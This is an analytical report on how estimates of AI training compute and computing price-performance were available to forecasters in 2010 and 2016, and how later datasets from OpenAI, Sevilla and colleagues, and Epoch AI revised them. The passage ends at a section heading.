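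### Compute figures in circulation by the end of 2016

Researchers knew well before the cutoff that a lack of computing power limited their work. At a conference in December 2015, Dally's *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* (2015) quoted a paper from that year arguing that the speed of computation was limiting progress in deep neural networks. Greg Diamos of Baidu told *EE Times* in September 2016 that faster processors would let his team run bigger models. He said the team trained on a subset of its data small enough to finish within months, and could have used machines at least 100 times faster. MIT's *ISCA 2017 Hardware Architectures for DNN Tutorial* (2017) reproduces the quotation and dates the article 27 September.

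Baidu also gave a figure for whole training runs. In the summary of a 2016 conference talk, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks at Scale*, Ehlsen (2016) wrote that each of Baidu's speech-recognition models took "in excess of 10 Exaflops to train". Ehlsen evidently meant a total of more than 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days. "Exaflops" often means 10^18 operations per second, but 10 exaflops in that sense would be roughly a hundred times the speed of the fastest computer then in existence. Baidu's paper on its Deep Speech 2 system had already mentioned "tens of exaFLOPs" for a single model in December 2015.

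Dally's October 2016 talk came closest to showing a trend. Besides the two image networks, Dally compared two generations of Baidu's speech recogniser, listing 80 billion operations and 7,000 hours of recorded speech for the 2014 version, and 465 billion operations and 12,000 hours for the 2015 version. Dally gave the growth in "training ops" as tenfold. This is the product of the two ratios, 5.8 and 1.7, so it holds only if both versions made the same number of passes through the data. A tenfold rise in one year means a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the 3.4 months that OpenAI announced in 2018.

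The match is mostly luck. The comparison has two points, both from one laboratory and chosen by a company that sold the chips. But it was public ten weeks before the cutoff, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that nobody in 2016 could have imagined growth that fast.

### Nvidia's three-point series

Nvidia did later show a short series of total training compute. Dally (2018), in *Scaling of Machine Learning*, listed these systems:

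| System | Year on the slide | Training compute | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft ResNet | 2015 | 7 × 10^18 FLOP | 60 million |
| Baidu Deep Speech 2 | 2016 | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 300 million |
| Google Neural Machine Translation | 2017 | 1 × 10^20 FLOP | 8.7 billion |

The first and last points give a doubling time of 6.3 months. This would have been very useful to a forecaster in 2016, but the earliest dated copy of the figures is from 24 March 2018. The same figures appear in Nvidia's undated slides, *Deep Learning AI In the Enterprise*, and Nvidia may have shown them at its keynote on 10 May 2017. *The NVIDIA GPU Tech Conference 2017 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith, 2017) mentions a passage on how faster chips let AI models grow more complex, but gives no numbers. All these dates fall after the cutoff, and the third point is for 2017, so the series in this form is backfilled for a 2016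 test. A version with only the first two points could have existed earlier, but Dally did not include one in the October 2016 talk.

Nvidia's figures are plausible for two of the three systems. The counts in *AI and compute* give about 10^19 FLOP for ResNet and about 2.5 × 10^19 for Deep Speech 2, both within a factor of two of Nvidia's. The dates are less reliable, since another slide in the same 2018 talk lists Deep Speech 2 under 2015.

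The translation system is a bigger problem, because OpenAI's figure for it is almost 70 times Nvidia's. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI's guess about the version that Google put into service. The two companies may also have had different systems in mind. A count of 8.7 billion parameters matches an experimental translator that Google researchers described in January 2017 in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. That translator used only a small part of its parameters for each word, which would explain why parameters grow 29-fold between Nvidia's last two points while training compute grows only fivefold.

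### Two ways to work out training compute

The two methods that OpenAI applied to VGG in *AI and compute* work for other systems too.

The first counts operations. A network does most of its work in pairs of one multiplication and one addition, one pair for each connection. If m is the number of pairs needed to process one example, n the number of examples and e the number of passes through them, then

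training compute = 2 × 3 × m × n × e.

The 2 is there because each pair is two operations. The 3 is there because training runs in two directions. The network first processes the example forwards to produce an answer, then works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward step, so together they take about three times as many as the forward step alone.

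The second method uses the hardware. With g chips, each with a top speed of s FLOP/s, running for t seconds at a fraction u of that speed,

training compute = g × s × t × u.

The fraction u, called utilisation, is below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI usually assumed 0.33 for GPUs and 0.17 for CPUs. The CPU figure matters for a 2010 reconstruction because few researchers trained on GPUs before 2012.

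The hardware method needs less information than counting, but OpenAI warns that it can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### AlexNet worked both ways

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives the size of every layer in AlexNet, so a reader can calculate the number of pairs. In the first layer, for example, each neuron has 363 connections because it takes input from a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours.

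| Layer | Neurons | Connections per neuron | Pairs per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105.4 |
| 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 223.9 |
| 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 149.5 |
| 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112.1 |
| 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 74.8 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 |
| Total | 659,272 | | about 724 |

(The paper prints a smaller number of neurons for the first layer, 253,440, which doesn't fit the layer's other dimensions. Using it would lower the total by less than 2%.)

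The paper also reports 1.2 million training images and roughly 90 passes. The count is therefore

2 × 3 × (0.724 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^6) × 90 = 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

*AI and compute* gives the same result but lists 0.75 billion pairs among the inputs, which would make the product 4.9 × 10^17. OpenAI probably used the more exact number in the calculation and rounded it for display.

For the hardware method, the paper gives two GTX 580 graphics cards and five to six days of training. Nvidia had published the card's specifications when it went on sale in 2010, and they imply a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With OpenAI's utilisation and 5.5 days of 86,400 seconds,

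2 × (1.58 × 10^12) × (5.5 × 86,400) × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

All the inputs to the count were public in 2012, as were all the inputs to the hardware calculation except the 33% utilisation. A reader in 2012 could have estimated that figure from AlexNet by dividing the count by what the two cards could have done at top speed, which gives 31%. The same calculation for VGG gives 32%. A forecaster in 2016 therefore had good reason to assume about 30% utilisation for systems whose papers gave only the hardware. That assumption would have been wrong for some systems, such as the heavily tuned Deep Speech 2, which comes out at about 60% on OpenAI's inputs.

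Dally counted multiplications and additions separately, while OpenAI counted each multiplication-addition pair as one operation, so Dally's 1.4 billion operations for AlexNet and OpenAI's 0.75 billion are nearly the same quantity. Putting Dally's number into the first formula without dropping the factor of 2 would double the answer.

### What a series derived in 2016 would have looked like

With AlexNet, presented in December 2012, as the starting point, the doubling time depends heavily on which later system ends the series.

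| Last system | Date of paper | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | December 2015 | 1.05 × 10^19 | 8.0 months |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 6.3 months |
| Google translation, research version | September 2016 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 5.1 months |
| Google translation, with OpenAI's guess for the version in service | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3.3 months |

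The first two values are counts. The third is estimated from the hardware used, 96 Nvidia K80 processors running for nine days. For the last row, OpenAI reasoned that Google's own data was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the research data, but that training passed through it once instead of ten times. That makes 10 to 100 times as much computation, and OpenAI used the geometric midpoint, about 32. At best, this value is derivable to within a tenfold range.

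Every row implies much faster growth than the textbook's 2.4-year doubling time for neurons. A forecaster who did the arithmetic would have seen that training compute was doubling in months, but not whether it took three months or eight. Over the next five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 180 if it doubled every eight months, and about 300,000 if it doubled every 3.3 months.

Other systems need more checking before they can be included. Xception, a Google image network posted in October 2016, would give 4.7 months if the first version of its paper already listed the 60 processors and 30 days that OpenAI used in its compute estimate.

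### Is it fair to credit a forecaster with the calculation?

There is a good case for treating compute estimates that could be calculated from public papers as available to forecasters. The calculation needs only multiplication, and engineers of the time plainly did it for their own systems, because Ehlsen and Dally could not otherwise have given the figures they did. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville went through decades of papers to count neurons, and counting operations for a dozen recent systems would have taken perhaps a week. Economists also let a forecasting method use any figure that was in print, whether or not a particular forecaster looked it up.

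The weak point in this reconstruction is the choice of measure, because training compute is the one that later research found most useful. A forecaster in 2016 might just as reasonably have tracked the number of neurons, as the textbook did, or parameters, or dataset size. Even in 2018, OpenAI had to argue that the relevant number was the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of the largest data centre.

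The systems in *AI and compute* may also differ from those a forecaster would have chosen at the time. The paper covers results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Its chart includes AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, but not the original AlphaGo, which a forecaster at the end of 2016 would probably have thought of first.

So a derived series is a fair test of whether extending the trend in training compute would have worked, but not of whether forecasters at the time ignored the evidence. The test should include a separate run on the textbook's neuron counts, which a forecaster could have looked up.

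The reconstruction should also choose systems by a rule that a forecaster could have written down in 2016, without knowing what came later. One candidate is to use winners of the annual image-recognition contest. Using AlexNet for 2012 and ResNet for 2015 gives a doubling time of eight months, the slowest in the table. This rule leaves out speech and translation, where training compute was growing faster.

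## How later datasets revised the training-compute record

A forecaster at the end of 2016 could have worked out from public papers that training compute was doubling every three to eight months. Compiled series began to appear in 2018, and their estimates of the doubling time ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first dataset, *AI and compute*, in May 2018. It covers 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. In November 2019 OpenAI added systems from ten older papers, starting with the perceptron of 1959. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest system of 2017. In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three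 Eras of Machine Learning*, with data on 123 systems. Epoch AI now maintains the data, and the web summary of *Compute Trends* refers readers to the group's newer estimate that compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

| Dataset | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 10 older papers | 1959–2012 | about 2 years |
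| Lyzhov, 2021 | 7 newer systems added | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 | 1952–2009 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, newer estimate | live database | recent years | 5.2 to 6 months |

The estimates differ because compilers changed the values for individual systems, changed which systems they included, covered a longer period, and redefined what they were measuring.

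### OpenAI's edits to its own page

OpenAI's 2018 article exists in at least two versions. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the text as it stood on 17 May 2018, a day after publication. In that version, OpenAI gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute. It compared this with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. At the Moore's law rate, compute would have grown only 12-fold since 2012. The current page gives 3.4 months for training compute, two years for Moore's law, and a 7-fold increase at the Moore's law rate. Both versions report 300,000-fold growth in training compute.

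OpenAI seems to have corrected a rounding error, probably without changing the data behind the trend. The chart caption that AI Impacts copied has the more exact figure of 3.43 months, which rounds to 3.4. The correction still matters to anyone who extends the trend, because over five years compute would grow about 145,000-fold if it doubled every 3.5 months and about 205,000-fold if it doubled every 3.4 months. A test with a cutoff in May 2018 should use the earlier wording.

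### The effect of a longer period

Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months from AlexNet to early 2022, much longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months. To find out why, they fitted a line to only the 31 systems in their dataset from the period OpenAI had covered, and got 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2. They had used twice as many systems as OpenAI, chosen by different rules, but their estimate for that period differed from OpenAI's by only 0.3 months.

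OpenAI's estimate was therefore close to the later one for the years it covered, 2012 to 2017. The web summary describes earlier analyses based on OpenAI's figures as biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. That is a fair criticism of analyses that extended the 3.4-month trend beyond 2017.

For December 2017 to February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than both this and the 3.7 months for the earlier part because the separate trend lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. A single line through all 93 systems spans that drop, so it is flatter than either of the separate lines.

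The twentyfold drop between the two trend lines comes largely from the mix of systems, not from laboratories suddenly cutting their training runs. Lengthening the period changed that mix. AlphaGo Zero and a few other very large systems pull up the end of the first line, while the second period has many more systems of ordinary size. When Sevilla and colleagues left out the systems they classed as large-scale, the drop shrank to about fivefold.

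In "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022), Sevilla et al. offer two readings of the same data. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large systems, paid for by big companies, may have split off in late 2015, so that OpenAI's trend line mixed two trends. They prefer the second reading because the single trend failed to predict what came after 2017 and because spending on the largest projects jumped. But they first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. It weakened further because Epoch AI later drastically lowered its compute estimates for some of the large-scale systems.

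### Changes to individual values

The table shows figures for the same systems in three vintages, in FLOP.

| System | OpenAI, 2018 | About 2022 | Epoch AI, recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 × 10^18 | 7.3 × 10^18 | 5.6 × 10^19 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Google Neural Machine Translation | 6.9 × 10^21 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
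| Xception | 4.5 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^20 |
| DeepStack (poker) | – | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| AlphaZero | on the chart only | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

(The 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero is 300,000 times the figure for AlexNet. The last column comes from a table with systems up to July 2025.)

Xception is the clearest case of noise. It was trained on 60 processors for 30 days, which works out to 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP under OpenAI's assumptions. The figure from about 2022 has the same digits but is a tenth as large, so someone probably misplaced the decimal point, an error that anyone could have caught by checking the figure against the hardware. With Epoch AI's date for AlexNet, September 2012, the error would have lengthened the doubling time between AlexNet and Xception from 4.9 months to 7.4.

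The change to Seq2Seq is harder to explain. OpenAI estimated the model's training compute with both of its methods and got 7.3 and 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP, so an arithmetic error is unlikely. One possible explanation is that a later compiler counted several networks, whereas OpenAI ignored ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks that produce a joint answer.

Assumptions about hardware can also shift many values at once. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed that graphics processors ran at 10% of their top speed, while OpenAI usually assumed 33%. For a system with known hardware and training time, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of 3.3.

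The training-compute estimate for DeepStack, a poker system, rose almost 100,000-fold. Errors that large can change which systems are included in a trend fit, as well as where they lie on the chart. Sevilla and colleagues excluded systems with unusually low compute for their time, and named poker as one of the fields these systems often came from. If a low estimate was wrong, the filter would have removed a system whose compute was ordinary for its time.

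Their uncertainty intervals don't cover such cases. They drew 1,000 random samples from the data, multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two, and refitted the line each time. This accounts for ordinary estimation error and sampling error, but not for a value that is wrong by a factor of ten or a systematic preference for certain kinds of system.

### The language models of 2007

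Epoch AI's table now includes two language models dated June 2007, KN-LM at 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP and SB-LM at 1.4 × 10^18. If these figures are right, both models used more training compute than AlexNet, the network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012.

These models predicted the next word of a text from counts of short word sequences in a very large collection of documents, and were not neural networks. The table lists 400 machines for the first model and 1,500 for the second. Its compute figures match about two days of running time for the first and one day for the second, if each machine performs roughly 10^10 operations a second, so the compilers presumably calculated compute from the hardware and running time.

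The 2022 dataset almost certainly lacked both models. The paper's reference list doesn't include the 2007 study that described them. Its trend for record-setting systems, each of which used more compute than any before it, also reaches only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP by 2009, and a 2007 system that used thousands of times more compute would have stood out in that trend.

Adding the two language models has little effect on the long-run trend. Epoch AI's table has 60 other values from before 2010, and a straight line through their logarithms gives a doubling time of 21.7 months. Including the two models shortens it to 20.5 months. The series covers almost 60 years, so two points near the end don't change the slope much. The 21.7-month figure is also very close to the 21.3 months that Sevilla and colleagues got from only 19 systems.

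The effect on the largest training runs is much greater. Without the 2007 models, the highest value in the table up to the end of 2010 is 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, for a speech-recognition language model from September 2010. With them, it is 26 times higher. The largest runs doubled about every 9 months from SB-LM to Google's 2016 translation system, but about every 3.5 months from AlexNet to the same system. A forecaster who tracks the largest run therefore has to decide first whether counting words on 1,500 machines is the same activity as training a network.

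OpenAI's definition would exclude it because the definition's unit measures "neural net operations", but a broader definition of machine learning would include it. For a test with a 2010 cutoff, the values can be derived if the 2007 study gave the number of machines and days, but the test should be run with and without those values.

The small systems added in later datasets also affect the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's table has 68 training-compute values for 2010 to 2016, many of them for small language models and image networks from 2014 to 2016. A line fitted to all 68 gives a doubling time of 7.4 months. The table is missing Deep Speech 2, one of OpenAI's original 15 systems.

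### Two translators under one name

Among systems from before the 2016 cutoff, estimates disagree most for Google's translation system. OpenAI's figure of 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP is 69 times the one on Nvidia's 2018 slide. OpenAI's figure includes a multiplier of about 32 for the version in service, and without it the two figures differ by a factor of about two.

The newer data also strengthen the suspicion that Nvidia had a different system in mind. Epoch AI lists Google's experimental translator of January 2017 at 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is almost exactly Nvidia's figure. A careful record would have three rows:

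| System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Experimental translator, January 2017 | 9.4 × 10^19 |
| Google translation, research version, September 2016 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Google translation, version in service | 2.1 × 10^21 to 2.1 × 10^22 |

Epoch AI's table includes the experimental translator but has only one row for the September 2016 system, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This corrects a small mistake in OpenAI's figure of 6.9 × 10^21, since the inputs in OpenAI's calculation multiply to 6.6 × 10^21. But the new figure keeps the multiplier of 32, which could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the table gives no error range. A reader would have to check OpenAI's appendix to learn that this value, one of the largest of 2016, is mostly a guess.

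### The fall in AlphaZero's value

AlphaZero's recorded training compute fell between datasets from 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, a factor of more than 300. AlphaGo Zero's fell by a factor of about 500. The figure for AlphaGo Master, a related program from 2017, fell from 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The three reductions are similar in size, which suggests that the definition of training compute changed. These programs learned partly or wholly by playing against themselves. Their networks ran many times to choose each move, and the programs then used the finished games to adjust the networks' weights. Someone compiling a dataset can count all of this computation or only the part that adjusted the weights.

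AlphaGo Zero's figures fit that explanation. Its network had about 46 million parameters and used most of them at each of the 361 points on a Go board. Its training data came to about 5.8 billion positions. With six operations for each use of a parameter, the adjustment alone took

6 × (4.6 × 10^7) × 361 × (5.8 × 10^9) = 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

close to Epoch AI's new value of 6.5 × 10^20. The old value would then include the games.

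Both definitions are defensible. Estimates for image networks exclude the work of producing the photographs, so excluding the games treats AlphaGo Zero the same way. But DeepMind, which built AlphaGo Zero, had to pay for the computation that generated the games. The older figures include that computation, so they are better for forecasting the demand for chips.

Epoch AI's table may mix the definitions, which is harder to defend. It still lists AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat a leading professional in 2016, at its old value of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. By these figures, AlphaGo Zero used only a third as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

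The change undermines OpenAI's well-known finding that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. With the new values, the increase is about 1,400-fold, and the doubling time between the two systems lengthens from 3.3 to 5.8 months.

The stall Lyzhov described also disappears in the revised data. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero on the old figures, but about 480 times as much on the new ones. Google's translation system now has the largest training compute of any system before 2018 in Epoch AI's table. Compute grew 47-fold in the 44 months between that system and GPT-3, doubling every 7.9 months.

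Researchers had suspected for some time that the AlphaGo programs distorted the trend. Sevilla and colleagues reran their analysis of record-setting systems without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. This changed the doubling time for compute after 2015 from about a year to about what it had been from 2010 to 2015.

These revisions came after the 2016 cutoff, so they can't affect what a forecaster knew, but they can affect how a forecast is scored. A 2016 forecast of the largest training run of 2017 would be scored against 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in OpenAI's data but 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP in Epoch AI's, where the largest value for that year belongs to an image network. A test therefore has to define "largest training run" before it scores the forecast.

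### Later fits for the years before each cutoff

Sevilla and colleagues published separate fits for two periods that end close to the two cutoff dates. For 1952 to 2009, they used 19 systems and found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval from 16.2 to 31.3. For 2010 to 2016, they used 20 systems and found a doubling time of 5.3 months, with an interval from 3.9 to 8.5.

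The numbers in the paper's text are less exact than those in its results tables. The abstract gives roughly 20 months for the period before 2010 and the conclusion gives 18, so a researcher should take the figure from the tables.

It would be tempting to give these two numbers to a forecaster of 2010 and a forecaster of 2016. They are truncated later data, for several reasons:

- Most of the individual values are backfilled.
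- Sevilla and colleagues looked for systems with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance or a notable practical use. A paper from 2009 could meet the citation test by 2022 without having met it in 2010.
- Their filter for unusually low values compares each system with others published within a year and a half. A system from late 2009 therefore stays in or drops out partly because of systems from 2010 and 2011.
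- They split the series at 2010 because they could see that growth sped up around then. A forecaster at the end of 2010 had no reason to start a new trend in that year.

The second fit, for 2010 to 2016, also seems to stop well before the end of 2016. The companion fit for 2016 to 2022 includes all 19 large-scale systems, and the paper elsewhere dates the first of these, an early version of AlphaGo, to autumn 2015. The earlier fit apparently ends just before that system. If so, it leaves out Google's translation system, Xception and Neural Architecture Search, which all appeared in time for the 2016 cutoff.

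The 7.4-month doubling time comes from 68 Epoch AI values that run to the end of 2016, but these too were taken from a later dataset and cut off at that date. The estimate lies within the other fit's interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months, so the two fits don't contradict each other. That interval is very wide for a forecaster, since it allows anything from about 130-fold to 43,000-fold growth over five years.

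Estimates of the pre-2010 trend changed much less. OpenAI put the doubling time for training compute at two years, Sevilla and colleagues put it at 21.3 months, and Epoch AI's larger table gives 21.7 months. The estimates stayed close even though later research greatly changed the list of systems.

### Missing figures in 2026

In 2016, many papers on leading systems included enough detail for a reader to calculate the training compute. Ten years later, the developers of the most advanced systems usually keep training compute secret. Costa found that 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers don't release the weights) in the August 2026 record had no estimate of training compute. The 19 included every closed system in the sample that was released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate.

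Whether a training-compute figure is missing depends on who built the system, whether they released the weights and when. If open-weight systems use less compute than the best closed ones, a trend fitted to the available values will flatten in the latest years even if the largest runs keep growing. Costa chose the 62 systems for an audit, so the proportions don't describe the whole industry, but the contrast between closed and open systems is too large to be an accident of selection.

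Outsiders guess at some of the figures missing from the training-compute record, and developers occasionally correct them. In March 2025 the blogger Willison (2025) quoted an author who had heard from Anthropic after publishing a piece. The company said its Sonnet 3.7 model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

A broader correction followed on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of training compute for the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged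 that disclosing this had a competitive downside.

At least one outside forecaster revised an estimate within a day of the announcement. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The commenter then halved the estimate of the hardware involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors to 25,000. The commenter also pointed out that, given the word "most", the largest Claude models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

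The discussion also exposed a problem with measuring compute in FLOP. The guess of 3 × 10^26 was for 8-bit operations, which chips typically perform twice as fast as 16-bit operations. OpenAI's 2018 rule counts each as one operation, so two training runs that occupy the same chips for the same time can differ by a factor of two in FLOP.

Newer training methods also raise the question of which stages a compute estimate should count. Developers pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further, for example to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning stage of one early model, OpenAI's o1, took less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o. But compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. Omitting it from an estimate made little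 difference at first but could soon leave out most of the total.

The newest model no longer always comes from the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the decrease to competition and lack of time, which led OpenAI to focus on further training a smaller model. A data series of flagship models would therefore show a fall at GPT-5 that a series of the largest runs would not.

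Anthropic's announcement gives an upper limit for most of its 2026 models but no exact figure for any. The record should list it as an upper limit, dated 4 December 2026. The correction was partly new information, since only Anthropic knew the real figures. But forecasters had known since March 2025 that one estimate for a Claude model was too high, and they could have allowed for others being too high as well.

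## The price of computing: series of the time and their revisions

Forecasters in 2010 and 2016 would have had to derive most figures for training compute, but they could look up the price of computing. Several authors had published price-performance series, some reaching back to the nineteenth century. The series available at the end of 2010 showed performance per dollar doubling every one to two years. Later studies of graphics chips, which AI researchers were just starting to use in 2010, found doubling times of two to five years.

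### Four series a forecaster could look up in 2010

The oldest is by Hans Moravec, whose history of AI researchers' machines is a by-product of the same work. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a dollar bought a thousand times more computing every two decades, which is a doubling time of two years. To compare machines of different designs, Moravec used the formula

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

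The numerator measures the information, in bits, that one operation delivers. The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication.

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) extended the list to 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and changed the unit to MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per $1,000 of computer. The doubling time was two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the late 1990s, so Moravec called the growth faster than exponential. According to *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), students in a New York University class supplied the data for 1987 to 1994, which were part of the evidence for the speed-up.

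The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of chart famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plotting calculations per second per $1,000 for about 50 machines from 1900 on. The chart's source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, has 16 entries, including both of Moravec's lists. The other sources are mostly computer histories and hobbyists' timelines, and the only dated magazine article is from December 1996. A second chart extends the curve through the twenty-first century, but its source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, is identical, so it adds no new data.

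*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices from 1850 to 2006, starting with a clerk adding by hand. No single speed test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several measures end to end, from addition time to standard test programs. To check whether the joins had introduced drift, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation in this test, and 410 billion times as fast according to the joined index.

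Nordhaus fitted a separate growth rate to each decade. From 1995 on, the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell at a logarithmic rate of 60.8% a year, halving every 1.1 years. It fell most slowly in the decade from 1975 to 1985, at 21.6% a year, halving every 3.2 years.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) uses a hardware forecast to estimate when computers could simulate a human brain. Its appendix fits a single line to MIPS per dollar, in 2007 prices, and finds tenfold growth every 5.6 years (a doubling time of 1.7 years). On LINPACK, a test of floating-point speed, tenfold growth took 7.7 years.

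They also fitted lines to 20-year stretches of the data, which gave times for tenfold growth of 3.5 to 8.7 years. Their forecasting formula treats this range as a 95% confidence interval, although the interval for the full fit was only 5.3 to 5.9 years. The wider range shows how much the growth rate had varied in the past, which is more useful to a forecaster.

| Series | Unit | Period | Machines | Doubling time |
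|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | MIPS per $1,000 | 1900–1997 | 150 | 2 years after the war, 1 year in the late 1990s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 1900 to late 1990s | about 50 | 2.0 years on average |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Computations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar | 1850–2006 | 253 | 1.1 years from 1995 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | MIPS per 2007 dollar | from 1944 | not given | 1.7 years on average |

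(The average for Kurzweil is Sandberg and Bostrom's fit to an earlier version of the data, from 1999.)

These four series share data and methods, so they are not independent measurements. Kurzweil used Moravec's data. Nordhaus began from Moravec's approach and relied on a list by John McCallum for machines up to 2003. Sandberg and Bostrom took their data from the same list, a copy of which survives as McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*. They note that their figure of 5.6 years agrees with the one they calculated from an earlier version of Nordhaus's data, but with so much shared material, this agreement is weak confirmation.

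The series also left out graphics cards, the hardware that would matter most for AI. The formula in the brain emulation roadmap gives a price of about $430 per GFLOPS (10^9 FLOP/s) in 2007. A footnote mentions a debate over whether graphics cards already offered the same performance for about $0.20. A forecaster who used the footnote's figure would have started from a price about 2,000 times lower.

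### Nordhaus's series in two vintages

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an archived draft dated 4 March 2002, shows how one of these series changed. It covers 187 devices, 66 fewer than the published article. Nordhaus had found some of Moravec's figures inaccurate and poorly documented, and began checking all the data against original sources.

The draft and the article give similar recent growth rates. The draft gives around 80% a year since 1990, and the article gives 60.8% a year from 1995. These percentages differ mainly because the first is ordinary annual growth and the second is a logarithmic rate. They correspond to doubling times of 1.2 and 1.1 years.

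The starting point, the speed of hand calculation, changed between the draft and the article. In the draft, a person adds two five-digit numbers by hand in 10 seconds and multiplies them in two minutes; in the article, these times are 7 and 80 seconds. The revision makes hand calculation about 1.5 times faster, which lowers every machine's advantage over it by the same factor but leaves growth between machines unchanged.

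The draft also has an error that could mislead anyone reusing Moravec's formula. In a worked example, Nordhaus converts 20 million additions a second into one million units of computer power, but the printed formula, which includes a scaling factor of 0.05, gives 32 million. Dividing by the 32 bits in a standard word removes the discrepancy.

The research group AI Impacts warns on its page *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* that the costs appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, but it does not settle why. The likely reason is that Nordhaus calculated the cost of using a machine for one second, while the other series divide the machine's purchase price by its speed. Nordhaus's draft assumes annual interest and depreciation of 30% of the purchase price, spread over 2,000 hours of use, so one second of use costs about one 24-millionth of the machine's price before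 operating costs. Both definitions give similar growth rates, but mixing them in one series would create a very large false fall in price.

### Whether growth was speeding up or slowing down in 2010

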